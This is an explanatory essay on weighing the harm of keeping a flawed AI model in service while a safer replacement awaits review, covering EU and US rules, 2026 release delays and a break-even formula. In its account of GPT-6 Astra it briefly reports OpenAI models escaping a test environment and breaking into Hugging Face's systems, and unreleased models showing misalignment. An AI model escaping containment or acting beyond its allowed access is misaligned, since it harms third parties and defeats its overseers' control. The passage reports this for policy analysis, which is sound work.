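# Counting the harms of delaying safer AI versions pending oversight review

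## What is weighed when a new AI version waits for review

Companies that run AI chatbots replace the model behind them every few weeks or months, and somebody usually checks the replacement before the public gets it. During the check, the old model keeps answering questions. If it behaves worse than its replacement, a quicker release would have spared some people from harm. But skipping the check may harm other people through a defect that a careful reviewer would have found. Drug regulators and their critics have argued for decades over how to weigh harm to these two groups, and AI companies and governments now face the same problem.

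Suppose a chatbot is known to sometimes go along with delusions in long conversations with people in mental distress, when it should question them and mention a crisis line. Engineers have trained a repaired model that makes this mistake far less often in their tests, but a reviewer needs a month to examine it. Meanwhile, the company can keep the flawed chatbot running, release the repaired model unexamined, or switch the service off. In practice, companies hardly ever do the last.

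The example is invented, but similar updates do happen. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 the company, which makes ChatGPT, updated its GPT-5 Instant model to recognise signs of distress better and to point people to crisis resources. Delays of about this length also happen. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off a release to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking.

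### What a version is, and why the old one stays on

A version is one fixed release of an AI model or of the product built on it. The model is a very large set of numbers that engineers set by training, and ordinary conversations do not change them afterwards. The company can change which version it serves, and users often can't tell from the name on the screen. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists models with fixed names alongside "chat-latest", a label the company moved to a new model every six to nine weeks in the second half of 2026, so a developer who used that label in September and again in December was using two different versions.

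An update, meaning any change that replaces one version with another, often changes how a model behaves while leaving most of its knowledge alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how engineers do this. They start from a base model already trained on a large body of data and train it further on examples of good answers written by people or existing models. Then they give it prompts, score its answers, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Changing the signals or their weights changes how the same base model ends up behaving.

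Engineers might repair the chatbot in the example by adding conversations with distressed people to the prompts and giving low scores to answers that feed a delusion. This can be quick, but the scoring affects the whole model rather than a single faulty part, so a repair to one behavior can disrupt another. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant to improve the length of answers, but its monitoring tools then detected a rise in flagged content.

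The predecessor is the version that stays in service while the new one waits. Companies keep it running mainly because people are using it, most of them for things unrelated to the flaw. After months of use, the company also knows a good deal about how it goes wrong, and other businesses have built software on it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, so that customers can test the replacement, although it allows itself a faster timetable where safety requires one. Some old versions remain available even after they are retired, as Claude Opus 3 did when Anthropic retired it in January 2026. Many users and researchers find that model particularly compelling.

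How users change versions affects the count of harms, because releasing a new version does not remove its predecessor everywhere at once. In ChatGPT the switch can be abrupt. When OpenAI removed its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer ones. A business that has tied its software to one version may stay on it for months, whatever a reviewer decides. A delay can harm only people who would have switched to the new version during that time, or who would have been affected by someone else's switch.

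### Delay harm and release harm

A review is a check that a company must or should finish before releasing a model. Company staff, outside evaluators or a government may do it. In 2025 OpenAI described its own process as a combination of automated test sets, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations that can block a launch, and a trial with a small number of users. Governments sometimes add a further delay. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked for a staggered release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, because of security concerns. The company may use a model internally before the public can, as *Beware delaying public deployment* points out about Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

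Delay harm is harm that the predecessor causes during the wait and the new version would have avoided. Suppose the flawed chatbot contributes to serious harm to 100 people in the month of the review, and the repaired one would have spared 70 of them. The delay harm is the harm to those 70 people. The other 30 would have been harmed under either version, so the review made no difference to them.

The figure also depends on what the company does in the meantime. It can change the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, as OpenAI did in April 2025 while it prepared to restore an older version. It can also send risky conversations to a different model, as OpenAI did in 2025 with those that showed signs of acute distress. If such a stopgap protects 50 of the 70, the delay harm falls to 20. Comparing the new version with an untouched predecessor overstates the harm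 of the delay if the company could easily have patched around the flaw.

Release harm is harm that the new version causes and that a review could have prevented. Suppose that in learning to be gentler, the repaired chatbot has also become more likely to reassure people about symptoms that need a doctor. Fifty people are seriously harmed before the company notices and carries out a rollback, withdrawing the update and restoring the predecessor. Those whom the predecessor would have reassured just as wrongly do not count towards release harm, since holding back the repair would not have helped them. If the reviewer's tests don't cover medical symptoms, perhaps none of the 50 count, because the version would have passed and caused much the same harm a month later.

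Release harm depends on the quality of the review as well as on the version's defects. A month of poor testing causes all the harm of a month's delay but prevents little release harm. A review can also prevent harm that its findings don't show. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a company to test a product and uses the results to decide whether it may go ahead. They note that such a regulator probably sets a higher bar than the company would set for itself, which gives the company a reason to test more. If engineers find and fix defects because they expect a review, those fixes count among the benefits of review.

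Both quantities are differences between what happens and what would have happened otherwise. They are hard to measure because only what happens can be observed, but raw totals would mislead. If a new version harms 1,000 people a month and would replace one that harms 3,000, holding it back means 2,000 more people are harmed each month.

Comparing the harms of delay with the harms that review prevents requires a common unit. For medicines, economists have used years of life. *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2006), a summary from the American economic research organisation NBER, describes a study that compared the life-years gained through faster access to drugs with those lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. AI harms are harder to express in such a unit. There is no agreed way to weigh the harm to a distressed person who receives bad advice against the harm to a hospital that loses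 its records to a hacker.

### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer can let a bad version through or hold a good one back. Writers on regulation call the first mistake a type I error and the second a type II error, borrowing the terms from statistics, and many of them think officials fear type I errors too much.

*The Australian experiment*, a study of how Australia decided which surgical and diagnostic procedures to pay for, compares two mistakes in a small table. If officials approve a harmful procedure, its victims can be identified and the error corrects itself, but neither is true if they reject a beneficial one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, written by critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has nearly the same table for medicines. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) describes an "invisible graveyard" of people who died while a good drug was unavailable.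 These sources are partisan, but academic work supports the underlying observation. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) concludes that the FDA puts far too much weight on errors of commission compared with errors of omission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes the bias worse.

Harm from a bad chatbot release is easy to trace. The release has a date, the conversation is saved, and anyone with access to the previous version can check whether it would have answered differently. A journalist can ask who approved the change.

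Delaying a chatbot repair differs somewhat from delaying a drug. A patient who dies for lack of an unapproved medicine dies of a disease, not from a company's product. A person harmed by the flawed chatbot has a saved conversation and a company to complain about, so the older version's victims may be easy to identify. The repair would have spared 70 of the 100 people in the example, but no investigator could tell which 70 were harmed because of the delay. The public will probably blame the company for the flaw, and is much less likely to blame the reviewer for the month's delay.

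The harms of delay can become visible, though. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against requiring government approval for AI models, describes a 1988 protest in which more than 1,000 patients and activists gathered outside the FDA's headquarters to seek access to experimental AIDS treatments. Those patients knew that they were ill and that treatments existed. Chatbot users seldom know that a repaired version is awaiting review, so similar pressure seems unlikely unless the company announces that version.

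The Australian table's other claim, about which error corrects itself, applies only partly to AI. A company can quickly undo a bad release when it runs the model on its own computers. In April 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to complete a rollback in ChatGPT once it had decided on one. But if a company publishes a model for others to run on their own machines, a rollback does not reach those copies. Holding a good version back for a month is milder than refusing it, because the wait ends. But the reviewer might extend the wait, and nobody outside has much reason to object.

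Reviewers' caution can come from real uncertainty as well as fear of blame, so they should not necessarily be bolder. Months of use have shown how the predecessor fails, but the new version has no such record. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet attach reliable probabilities to the harms of the most advanced AI models, or even list those harms in full, whereas drug regulators mostly know where to look. A reviewer who holds a version back for these reasons may be mistaken, but is not just protecting a career. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) suggests a more even-handed approach to drug approval, which is to weigh the harm of each error and choose the standard that minimizes the expected total. Neither error then takes absolute priority. The hard part for AI is deciding how much weight to give a harm that nobody has seen yet.

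### Repairs, stronger models and new products

Arguments about delay often run together three situations in which the stakes are quite different.

One kind of update, the plain repair, changes how a model tends to behave and leaves its capability roughly where it was. Some repairs are trivial. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut down on teasing phrases at the end of answers, and delaying that update by a month would have hurt nobody. Others are serious, such as the distress update of October 2025. Delay does the clearest harm when the repair is serious, and the reviewer's job is then fairly narrow. The reviewer has to confirm that the flaw has shrunk and look for regressions, or ways the update is worse than its predecessor, since the repair should not have given the model any new ability for a criminal to exploit.

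A new model that behaves better and can also do more is a harder case. Companies tend to present the two improvements together; OpenAI explains that it retires old models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones. The chatbot's next model might treat distressed users far better and also be much more skilled at breaking into computers. Both of the 2026 waits that Johnson and Stan report were over security, not how a chatbot treats its users. The users who gain from the better behaviour may not be the people put at risk, since a hacker's victims may never have opened the chatbot. The harm from delay is as real as with a repair, but the possible harm from release is larger and much harder to estimate.

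A new product with no predecessor, such as the first AI system to do a particular job, has no flawed version in service, so reviewing it causes no delay harm in the sense used above. A slow approval can still postpone benefits. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* lists faster diagnosis, better-defended hospitals and earlier drug discoveries among them, and a complete account of a review ought to include such benefits. They apply to a stronger model as well, on top of any delay harm. But they are forecasts about something that few people have used, whereas a predecessor's harms are happening now and somebody could in principle count them. The question of whether a review keeps a worse version in service arises in full only for repairs and for stronger models.

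It is not always obvious whether an update is a repair or a new model. Carpenter and Ezell point out that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can alter its behaviour or capabilities, and so can the software that other companies build around it. That makes it hard for a regulator to say what counts as new. If repairs went through review faster than new models, companies would have a reason to call more of their updates repairs. A reviewer would have to test what the model can do before accepting that label, which would take up some of the time the faster review was supposed to save.

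## Which AI updates are reviewed before release, and how long the wait lasts

As of December 2026, a company that wants to update a chatbot in the European Union or the United States does not normally need government permission and does most of the reviewing itself. European rules specify when an update requires a new assessment, and American officials may ask to examine a very capable model before its public release. The best-known delays of 2026 lasted about two to six weeks, and concerns about hacking caused nearly all of them.

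### When an update needs a new assessment in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show that they meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Act in some other way.

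The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the text of the safety chapter, which covers "systemic risks". Every signatory must consider four of them: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and people losing control of a model. Before a company first puts a model on the EU market, it must identify the risks, test for them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. It also sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, normally by the day of release. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release.

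Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a company must update its report on a model already in use when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety "has been materially undermined". One example is a material change in the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) or its affordances (the tools and access it has), including a change that comes from further training. If the company makes such a change on purpose and wants to release it, it must first update the report and finish the full assessment, which can delay the release.

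It is unclear whether the rule applies to a pure safety repair, such as the earlier example of fixing a chatbot that goes along with delusions. Taken alone, the example about propensities covers the repair, because it involves further training to change what the model tends to do, and the example is not limited to changes for the worse. But the listed examples are meant as grounds for thinking that the case for the model's safety has weakened, and making a chatbot feed fewer delusions hardly weakens that case. The Code also says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and that its measures should be interpreted according to their purpose. The better reading is probably that a pure repair does not need a full assessment.

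The company still has to check for regressions before it can reasonably conclude that the repair has made nothing else worse and that the model's safety case still holds. The Code already requires lighter checks, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. A repair that passed these checks could be released without the full assessment, but if they revealed a material new danger, the company would have to do the full assessment.

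The chatbot's flaw also may not count as a systemic risk. The drafters mention public mental health among the subjects a company should consider when it draws up its list. But they also say that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a chatbot does not need to be very advanced to agree with someone's delusion. A company could therefore decide that the flaw falls outside the chapter. It would then have no duty under the chapter to make the repair or to assess the repair's effect on distressed users.

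If the flaw does count, the company cannot leave the predecessor running without further action. Serious incidents are a reason to update the report. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the company must add safeguards and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. For the chatbot, that might mean sending conversations with distressed people to a safer model while the repair is being assessed.

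### Twenty business days

The Code sets no waiting period. Its closest requirement is that the people who test a model have enough time to design and run their evaluations and analyse the results. The drafters suggest that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

The wait may be shorter than that, because a company can start testing while its engineers are still working on other parts of the product, and it need not repeat earlier assessments that still hold. The wait may also be longer if the tests reveal a problem, because the engineers then have to fix it and the evaluators have to test again. For a full assessment, the company must normally bring in independent evaluators too, and the search for them can add to the wait. The drafters' example of a reasonable search is a public call that stays open for another 20 business days, although a sensible company would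 begin it early.

OpenAI has usually updated the model behind its "chat-latest" label every six to nine weeks. If each new model had needed 20 business days of testing after it was finished, it would have waited four weeks, or roughly half the usual time between updates.

### The "similarly safe or safer" test

Appendix 2 of the Code offers lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model the company chooses. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have gone through a full assessment with a report to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

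The company then compares the two models on each systemic risk. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm. The new model's scores on quick tests of general capability and of capabilities that bear on the risk must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor increase if it does not materially raise the risk. It must also know of no other difference in safeguards or behaviour that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

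An update that only fixes a model's behaviour could pass this test. A new chatbot that treats distressed users far better but is also much better at mathematics and programming would fail, because its general capability has risen by more than a minor amount. The drafters' caution is understandable, since a model that can do no more than its predecessor is unlikely to make new kinds of attack possible, and capability scores are fairly quick to check. But the test doesn't help with the harder case of an update that improves both behaviour and capability, because better behaviour cannot make up for higher scores, however many people it would spare from harm.

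The reference model must be safe, so a company cannot use the predecessor as the reference for a risk if the predecessor's flaw makes that risk unacceptable. It has to find another model to compare the repair with, or do without the lighter treatment. A repair to a mildly flawed model may therefore qualify more easily than a repair to a badly flawed one.

A company whose model passes the test must still run the quick tests and justify the comparison to the AI Office, but it no longer needs outside evaluators for that risk. If the model passes for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code otherwise requires for a company's most capable models.

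### What the American rules require

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The model then goes to "trusted partners" that the developer and the government select together, so the general public may wait more than 30 days.

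The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or advance clearance. But Levi and colleagues point out that a company that refuses to take part may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. A fix to how a chatbot treats distressed people would fall under the scheme only if the model were also very good at hacking.

It is hard to tell how long these reviews take, because the government had not published the details by early September. When officials briefed some companies on the framework in August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the companies did not know how long a review would last or who would carry it out. A month later, Fortune (2026) described a loosely defined agreement with private terms. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the government gives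 repairs a faster route than new models.

Two states have laws that apply to new models, but neither makes a company wait for approval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a report before or at the same time as it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The statute does not define "substantially modified", so it is uncertain whether a repair counts. The largest developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks, defined as dangers that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A chatbot that harmed hundreds of users one by one would not meet that definition.

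Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, and both rely on published information and incident reports. Under either law, a company that has finished its testing can publish its report and release the update the same day.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation on testing and auditing (Amodei, 2026). According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the tests would be mandatory, and government agencies or organisations that they license would carry them out. That would turn a voluntary wait into a legal requirement, at least for the most capable models.

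### The delays of 2026

Most of the prominent delays of 2026 were over hacking, and none is a clear case of a safer version waiting while a more harmful one stayed in service. They show how long a review or a security measure can last, but not how much harm delay causes.

**Claude Fable 5, June.** The first case involved a model that was already on sale. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials were worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards to get help finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow. The department let some users return to Mythos on 27 June, MeriTalk reports, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable came back on 1 July, after 19 days. The Next Web's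 *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* adds that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, stayed available throughout Fable's suspension. Anthropic seems to regard it as safer than Fable, at least on hacking. To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, and any request to Fable that it blocks goes to Opus 4.8 instead. The suspension had much the same effect as a rollback. Customers lost a useful tool, but that does not mean the older model was causing harm that Fable would have avoided.

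The delay to GPT-5.6 in June and July is closer to an ordinary review. In the second half of June, the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and technology policy asked for a staggered release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites a person familiar with the request, who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The Commerce Department agreed to a wider release after more government testing, as Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reports. OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, two or three weeks after news of the request.

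Most users stayed on GPT-5.5 and other earlier models in the meantime. OpenAI objected that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not become normal. This objection is about lost benefits and is not evidence that GPT-5.5 behaved worse than its replacement.

**GPT-6 Astra, August to September** OpenAI voluntarily slowed this release. In early August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, the highest level in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

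The release began on 3 September, about four weeks after the announcement. It is uncertain how much of that time was delay, since Fortune reports that OpenAI did not say how long the delay was. Even then, OpenAI released Astra in stages. Selected organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

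Astra is the only case here with figures that make the predecessor look worse. OpenAI tested how the models responded to attempts to trick them into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, so Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as many as Sol did. If attackers were using Sol in August, some of their victims might have been better off had Astra already replaced it.

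But counting those victims as delay harm has two problems. Astra is better at hacking than Sol, so each request that gets past its safeguards could do more damage. And the Astra of early August may have refused far less often. OpenAI explains that preparing the model for release required stronger protections against misuse, so the wait may have produced part of the improvement. It would be fairer to compare Sol with the version of Astra that OpenAI could have released in August. That version might have been worse in other ways too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably pursue the goals their developers intended.

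The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model, announced on 30 November, fits the question least well. Johnson calls it a release delay, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Ortutay both report that it applies to training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, and that its current models remain available. Amodei wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and he said that no particular incident prompted the decision. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

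No finished version is waiting for review. The postponement could cause delay harm later if the new model reaches the public six weeks late and behaves better than the one it replaces. Nobody can estimate that harm yet because the model does not exist.

The same essay mentions another pause that fits much better, because Anthropic had newer models it could have released while the public went on using older ones. The company had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models, and delayed some launches, because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough for more capable models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports this pause. Amodei, as Johnson quotes him, does not name the models or say how long they would wait. Without the names, outsiders cannot test whether the older models were any worse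 for their users.

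## How to calculate whether a review is worth its delay

A review is worth its delay if it prevents more harm than the predecessor causes during the delay. Seven quantities are enough for a rough estimate. A company can measure some of them fairly well but can only guess at others, and the answer often depends on the guesses.

### The break-even delay

Suppose people use a chatbot N times a day. The predecessor does serious harm at a rate of h0 per use. The new version has a lower rate, h1, leaving aside any flaw that nobody has noticed yet. Each day of waiting then costs N × (h0 − h1) serious harms, and a review of D days costs

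delay harm = N × D × (h0 − h1)

Only the days that the review adds belong in D. If the engineers need another week to prepare their servers anyway, that week does not count.

The benefit of the review depends on hidden flaws. Let p be the chance that the new version has a serious one, q the chance that the review finds it, and L the number of serious harms that finding it avoids. On average,

harm prevented = p × q × L

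L covers only the harm done before a rollback, so it is usually much smaller than all the harm the flaw could ever do.

The review breaks even when the two amounts are equal. Solving for D gives

break-even delay = (p × q × L) ÷ (N × (h0 − h1))

A review that takes longer than this does more harm than good on average. More elaborate models include similar terms. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines when to publish AI models for anyone to download. Its calculation also subtracts a penalty for each year of delay and the harm that builds up before release, and it adds terms for what attackers and defenders obtain in the meantime.

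### An invented example

Suppose people use the chatbot 100 million times a day. If the previous version causes 2 serious harms per million uses and the new version causes 1, each day of waiting adds 100 serious harms, and a 30-day review adds 3,000.

Suppose also that the new version has a 2% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and that the review has a 50% chance of finding such a flaw. The review then has a 1% chance of catching a flaw. To make up for 3,000 harms, L must exceed 300,000.

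An ordinary flaw falls far short of that. Suppose it adds 10 harms per million uses, making the new version more than five times as harmful as its predecessor. It causes 1,000 extra harms a day, so if the company rolls the update back after four days, L is 4,000. A 1% chance of avoiding 4,000 harms prevents 40 on average, far fewer than the 3,000 caused by the delay. The break-even delay is under ten hours.

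The same flaw would have to last 300 days for L to reach 300,000. That could happen if the harm is slow to appear. For example, a chatbot that wrongly reassures people about their symptoms might do damage for months before anyone connects their illnesses to an update. How quickly a company notices a flaw after release therefore matters as much as how severe the flaw is.

For an ordinary flaw, the number of users doesn't change the break-even delay, because the flaw and the delay both do more harm in a popular chatbot. If the flaw adds k harms per use and the company takes T days to remove it, L is N × k × T, and N cancels out of the break-even delay. N doesn't cancel when a single misuse could do enormous damage, because a larger audience then raises the harm from waiting without raising L in proportion.

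### How much the answer moves

This table gives the break-even delay for other values of p and L, with q still at 50% and each day of delay still causing 100 harms.

| Chance of the flaw (p) | L = 4,000 | L = 300,000 | L = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3 minutes | 4 hours | 5 days |
| 0.1% | 29 minutes | 1.5 days | 50 days |
| 2% | 10 hours | 30 days | 1,000 days |
| 20% | 4 days | 300 days | 10,000 days |

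In this table, a month's review is never worth its delay for a flaw that the company can quickly roll back, even if one new version in five has it. The last column represents an irreversible catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted attack that seriously harms ten million people. The 30-day review is well worth its delay if the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1%, but it is six times too long if the chance is 0.01%.

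Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely, so two sensible reviewers could use the same formula and disagree completely. It may be easier to find the chance at which a review breaks even. For a 30-day review and a loss of ten million, that chance is 0.06%. The reviewers can then debate whether the real chance is higher or lower. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this for scientific progress, which brings benefits but may also hasten an era of engineered biological disasters. In a simple version of its model, the benefits of a year of science outweigh the harms if that year of science adds less than about 0.2% a year to the risk of death.

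L counts only the harm that the new version adds, so the last column applies mostly to stronger models, not to plain repairs. If a version might have several flaws, the reviewer can calculate p × q × L for each and add the results, keeping in mind that a test that often catches bad medical advice may be nearly useless for catching a flaw that could cause a catastrophe.

### When to stop testing

The break-even delay is an upper limit, and the best review is usually shorter. Reviewers tend to find the most problems in the first days of testing, because they can run the quick and reliable tests first. After that, q rises more slowly, while each day of waiting does as much harm as the one before.

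The reviewer should therefore continue only while

(another day's gain in q) × p × L > N × (h0 − h1)

In the example with L at 300,000, p × L is 6,000 and each day of delay allows 100 harms, so another day is worthwhile if it raises q by more than about 1.7 percentage points. Suppose q reaches 30% after 3 days, 45% after 10 and 50% after 30. A 3-day review prevents 1,800 harms and allows 300, for a net gain of 1,500. A 10-day review prevents 2,700 and allows 1,000, for a net gain of 1,700. A 30-day review prevents 3,000 and allows 3,000, so the last 20 days cancel the whole gain. If a test gives no results until it is finished, the reviewer has to weigh all its days together.

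*The Challenger* (2025), a study of when an organisation should replace one machine learning model with another, describes a similar conflict between waiting for more data to reduce statistical doubt and stopping early to gain the value of timely adoption. It also notes that reconsidering the decision often shortens the delay but requires more retraining and validation, while steadily lengthening the intervals between checks limits the retraining. A reviewer might likewise set decision points at days 3, 10 and 30 instead of fixing a single end date.

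The hard part is knowing how much is left to find. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a statistical rule for stopping testing once an upper estimate of the probability of failures not yet seen falls below a chosen threshold. That could help a reviewer judge whether q is still rising. But the rule doesn't account for the harm of waiting, so the reviewer would have to choose a looser threshold when the predecessor is dangerous.

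### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats h1 as known, but engineers estimate it from their own tests, and a repair may work less well in real conversations than in those tests. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the new version causes 4 harms per million uses, twice as many as its predecessor. The expected value of h1 then rises from 1 to 1.6, and the expected cost of waiting falls from 100 harms a day to 40. The review also becomes more useful, since it might reveal that the repair has failed. The reviewer must not count this doubt in both h1 and p.

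The formula also adds up harms as if they were all alike, and there are no agreed weights for correcting this. Phil Koopman, who writes about the safety of automated vehicles, thinks a single weighted total is the wrong approach. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that automated cars replace every human driver and cut American road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have run a red light. Few people would accept that result, even though total deaths would have fallen by three quarters.

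Koopman would instead set several minimum conditions, including no increase in total harm and no substantial shift of risk onto an identifiable group. A chatbot update that spared many distressed adults but harmed more teenagers than the current version would fail, even if it reduced total harm. The conditions protect groups when a total can conceal harm to them, but delaying the update would leave the adults exposed to harm it would have prevented. The current version may also fail the conditions, since its harms fall mainly on people in distress, so applying them only to the update would unfairly favor the current version.

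A review can also improve later reviews. Suppose this review produces a test that raises q by ten percentage points for each of the next ten updates. If those updates have the same p and L, the test is worth 10 × 2% × 10% × L, or twice what the review was worth on its own. But companies also learn from releasing products, so only lessons they would not have learned from a release count in favour of the delay.

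### Losses that nobody can undo

A calculation based only on expected harm counts 3,000 certain harms the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of three million. Some people would accept the certain harms to avoid the gamble, especially if the larger loss might make recovery impossible.

Even a company that doesn't mind risk has a reason to be cautious, because it can still release a model after waiting a month but can't take back one it has published for download. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how firms adopt AI, illustrates the value of keeping that choice. If the future becomes more uncertain but no better or worse on average, the value of committing at once doesn't change, while the value of waiting stays the same or, often, rises, because a firm that waits can adopt the technology if things go well and decline it if they don't. But a small trial with a limited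 possible loss can gain value in the same way, so uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing.

The predecessor's harms can be permanent too, for instance if some of the 3,000 people in the example die. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) discusses a similar problem in climate policy, where a planner can cut emissions now or first learn how sensitive the climate is. It explains that waiting can be best if the planner learns quickly and the climate changes slowly. Slow learning and fast-approaching tipping points favour early action, because the emissions released in the meantime stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

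Delay can reduce some existential risks while increasing others. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying superintelligent AI would give people more time to make it safe, but would also prolong their exposure to other dangers the AI might reduce, such as those from synthetic biology.

The reply is convincing for plain repairs, which add little that could cause a catastrophe, but less so for a much more capable model. The harm from a 30-day wait stops growing when the wait ends, but the harm from a catastrophe might keep growing and leave nobody able to correct it. That is a good reason to give a catastrophe extra weight, but only if the review has a real chance of finding the danger. If that chance, q, is close to zero, the wait harms the 3,000 people and leaves the catastrophe almost as likely.

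### When to install a security patch

System administrators faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. When a software maker issues a patch for a security hole, an administrator who installs it at once may find that the patch is defective, and one who waits may suffer a break-in. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, recommend installing it at the earliest time when

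(chance of a bad patch × cost of recovering from it) + cost of installing ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of recovering from it

The calculation for security patches assumes that the chance of a bad patch falls with time, because other people install it and report problems, while the chance of a break-in rises as attackers learn about the hole and share tools. It also assumes that each organisation's costs stay constant and that the administrator cannot switch the service off.

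To find out how often patches fail, the researchers examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public database of security flaws. Of these, 24 had no patch to assess. Another 92 had patches that were never revised and seemed safe. Software makers revised or withdrew the patches for the remaining 20, about 18% of the 112 with patches. Half of the problems came to light within about 17 days, but one took 500. Shostack, a co-author, later put the failure rate at about one patch in six, with most replacements coming within roughly 30 days.

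The researchers suggest installing patches after either 10 or 30 days, when the rate of new problems drops noticeably. Those dates come from only one side of the inequality, because the researchers could not estimate a general chance of a break-in. Many victims never reported attacks, and the risk varied greatly between organisations. They accept that a site at very high risk, with the staff to test patches itself, may be right to install at once.

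By the marginal rule, the total risk is lowest when the extra risk of a break-in from waiting another day equals the fall in the risk of a bad patch. This may happen before or after the two risks are equal, although Beattie and colleagues also describe the point where they are equal as the one that minimises the total.

They note in a footnote that waiting would become much less effective if everyone did it, because nobody would install the patch early and discover its faults. An official review that holds a chatbot update back from all users has the same weakness, because the reviewer has to find the flaws by testing, without reports from early users.

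### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

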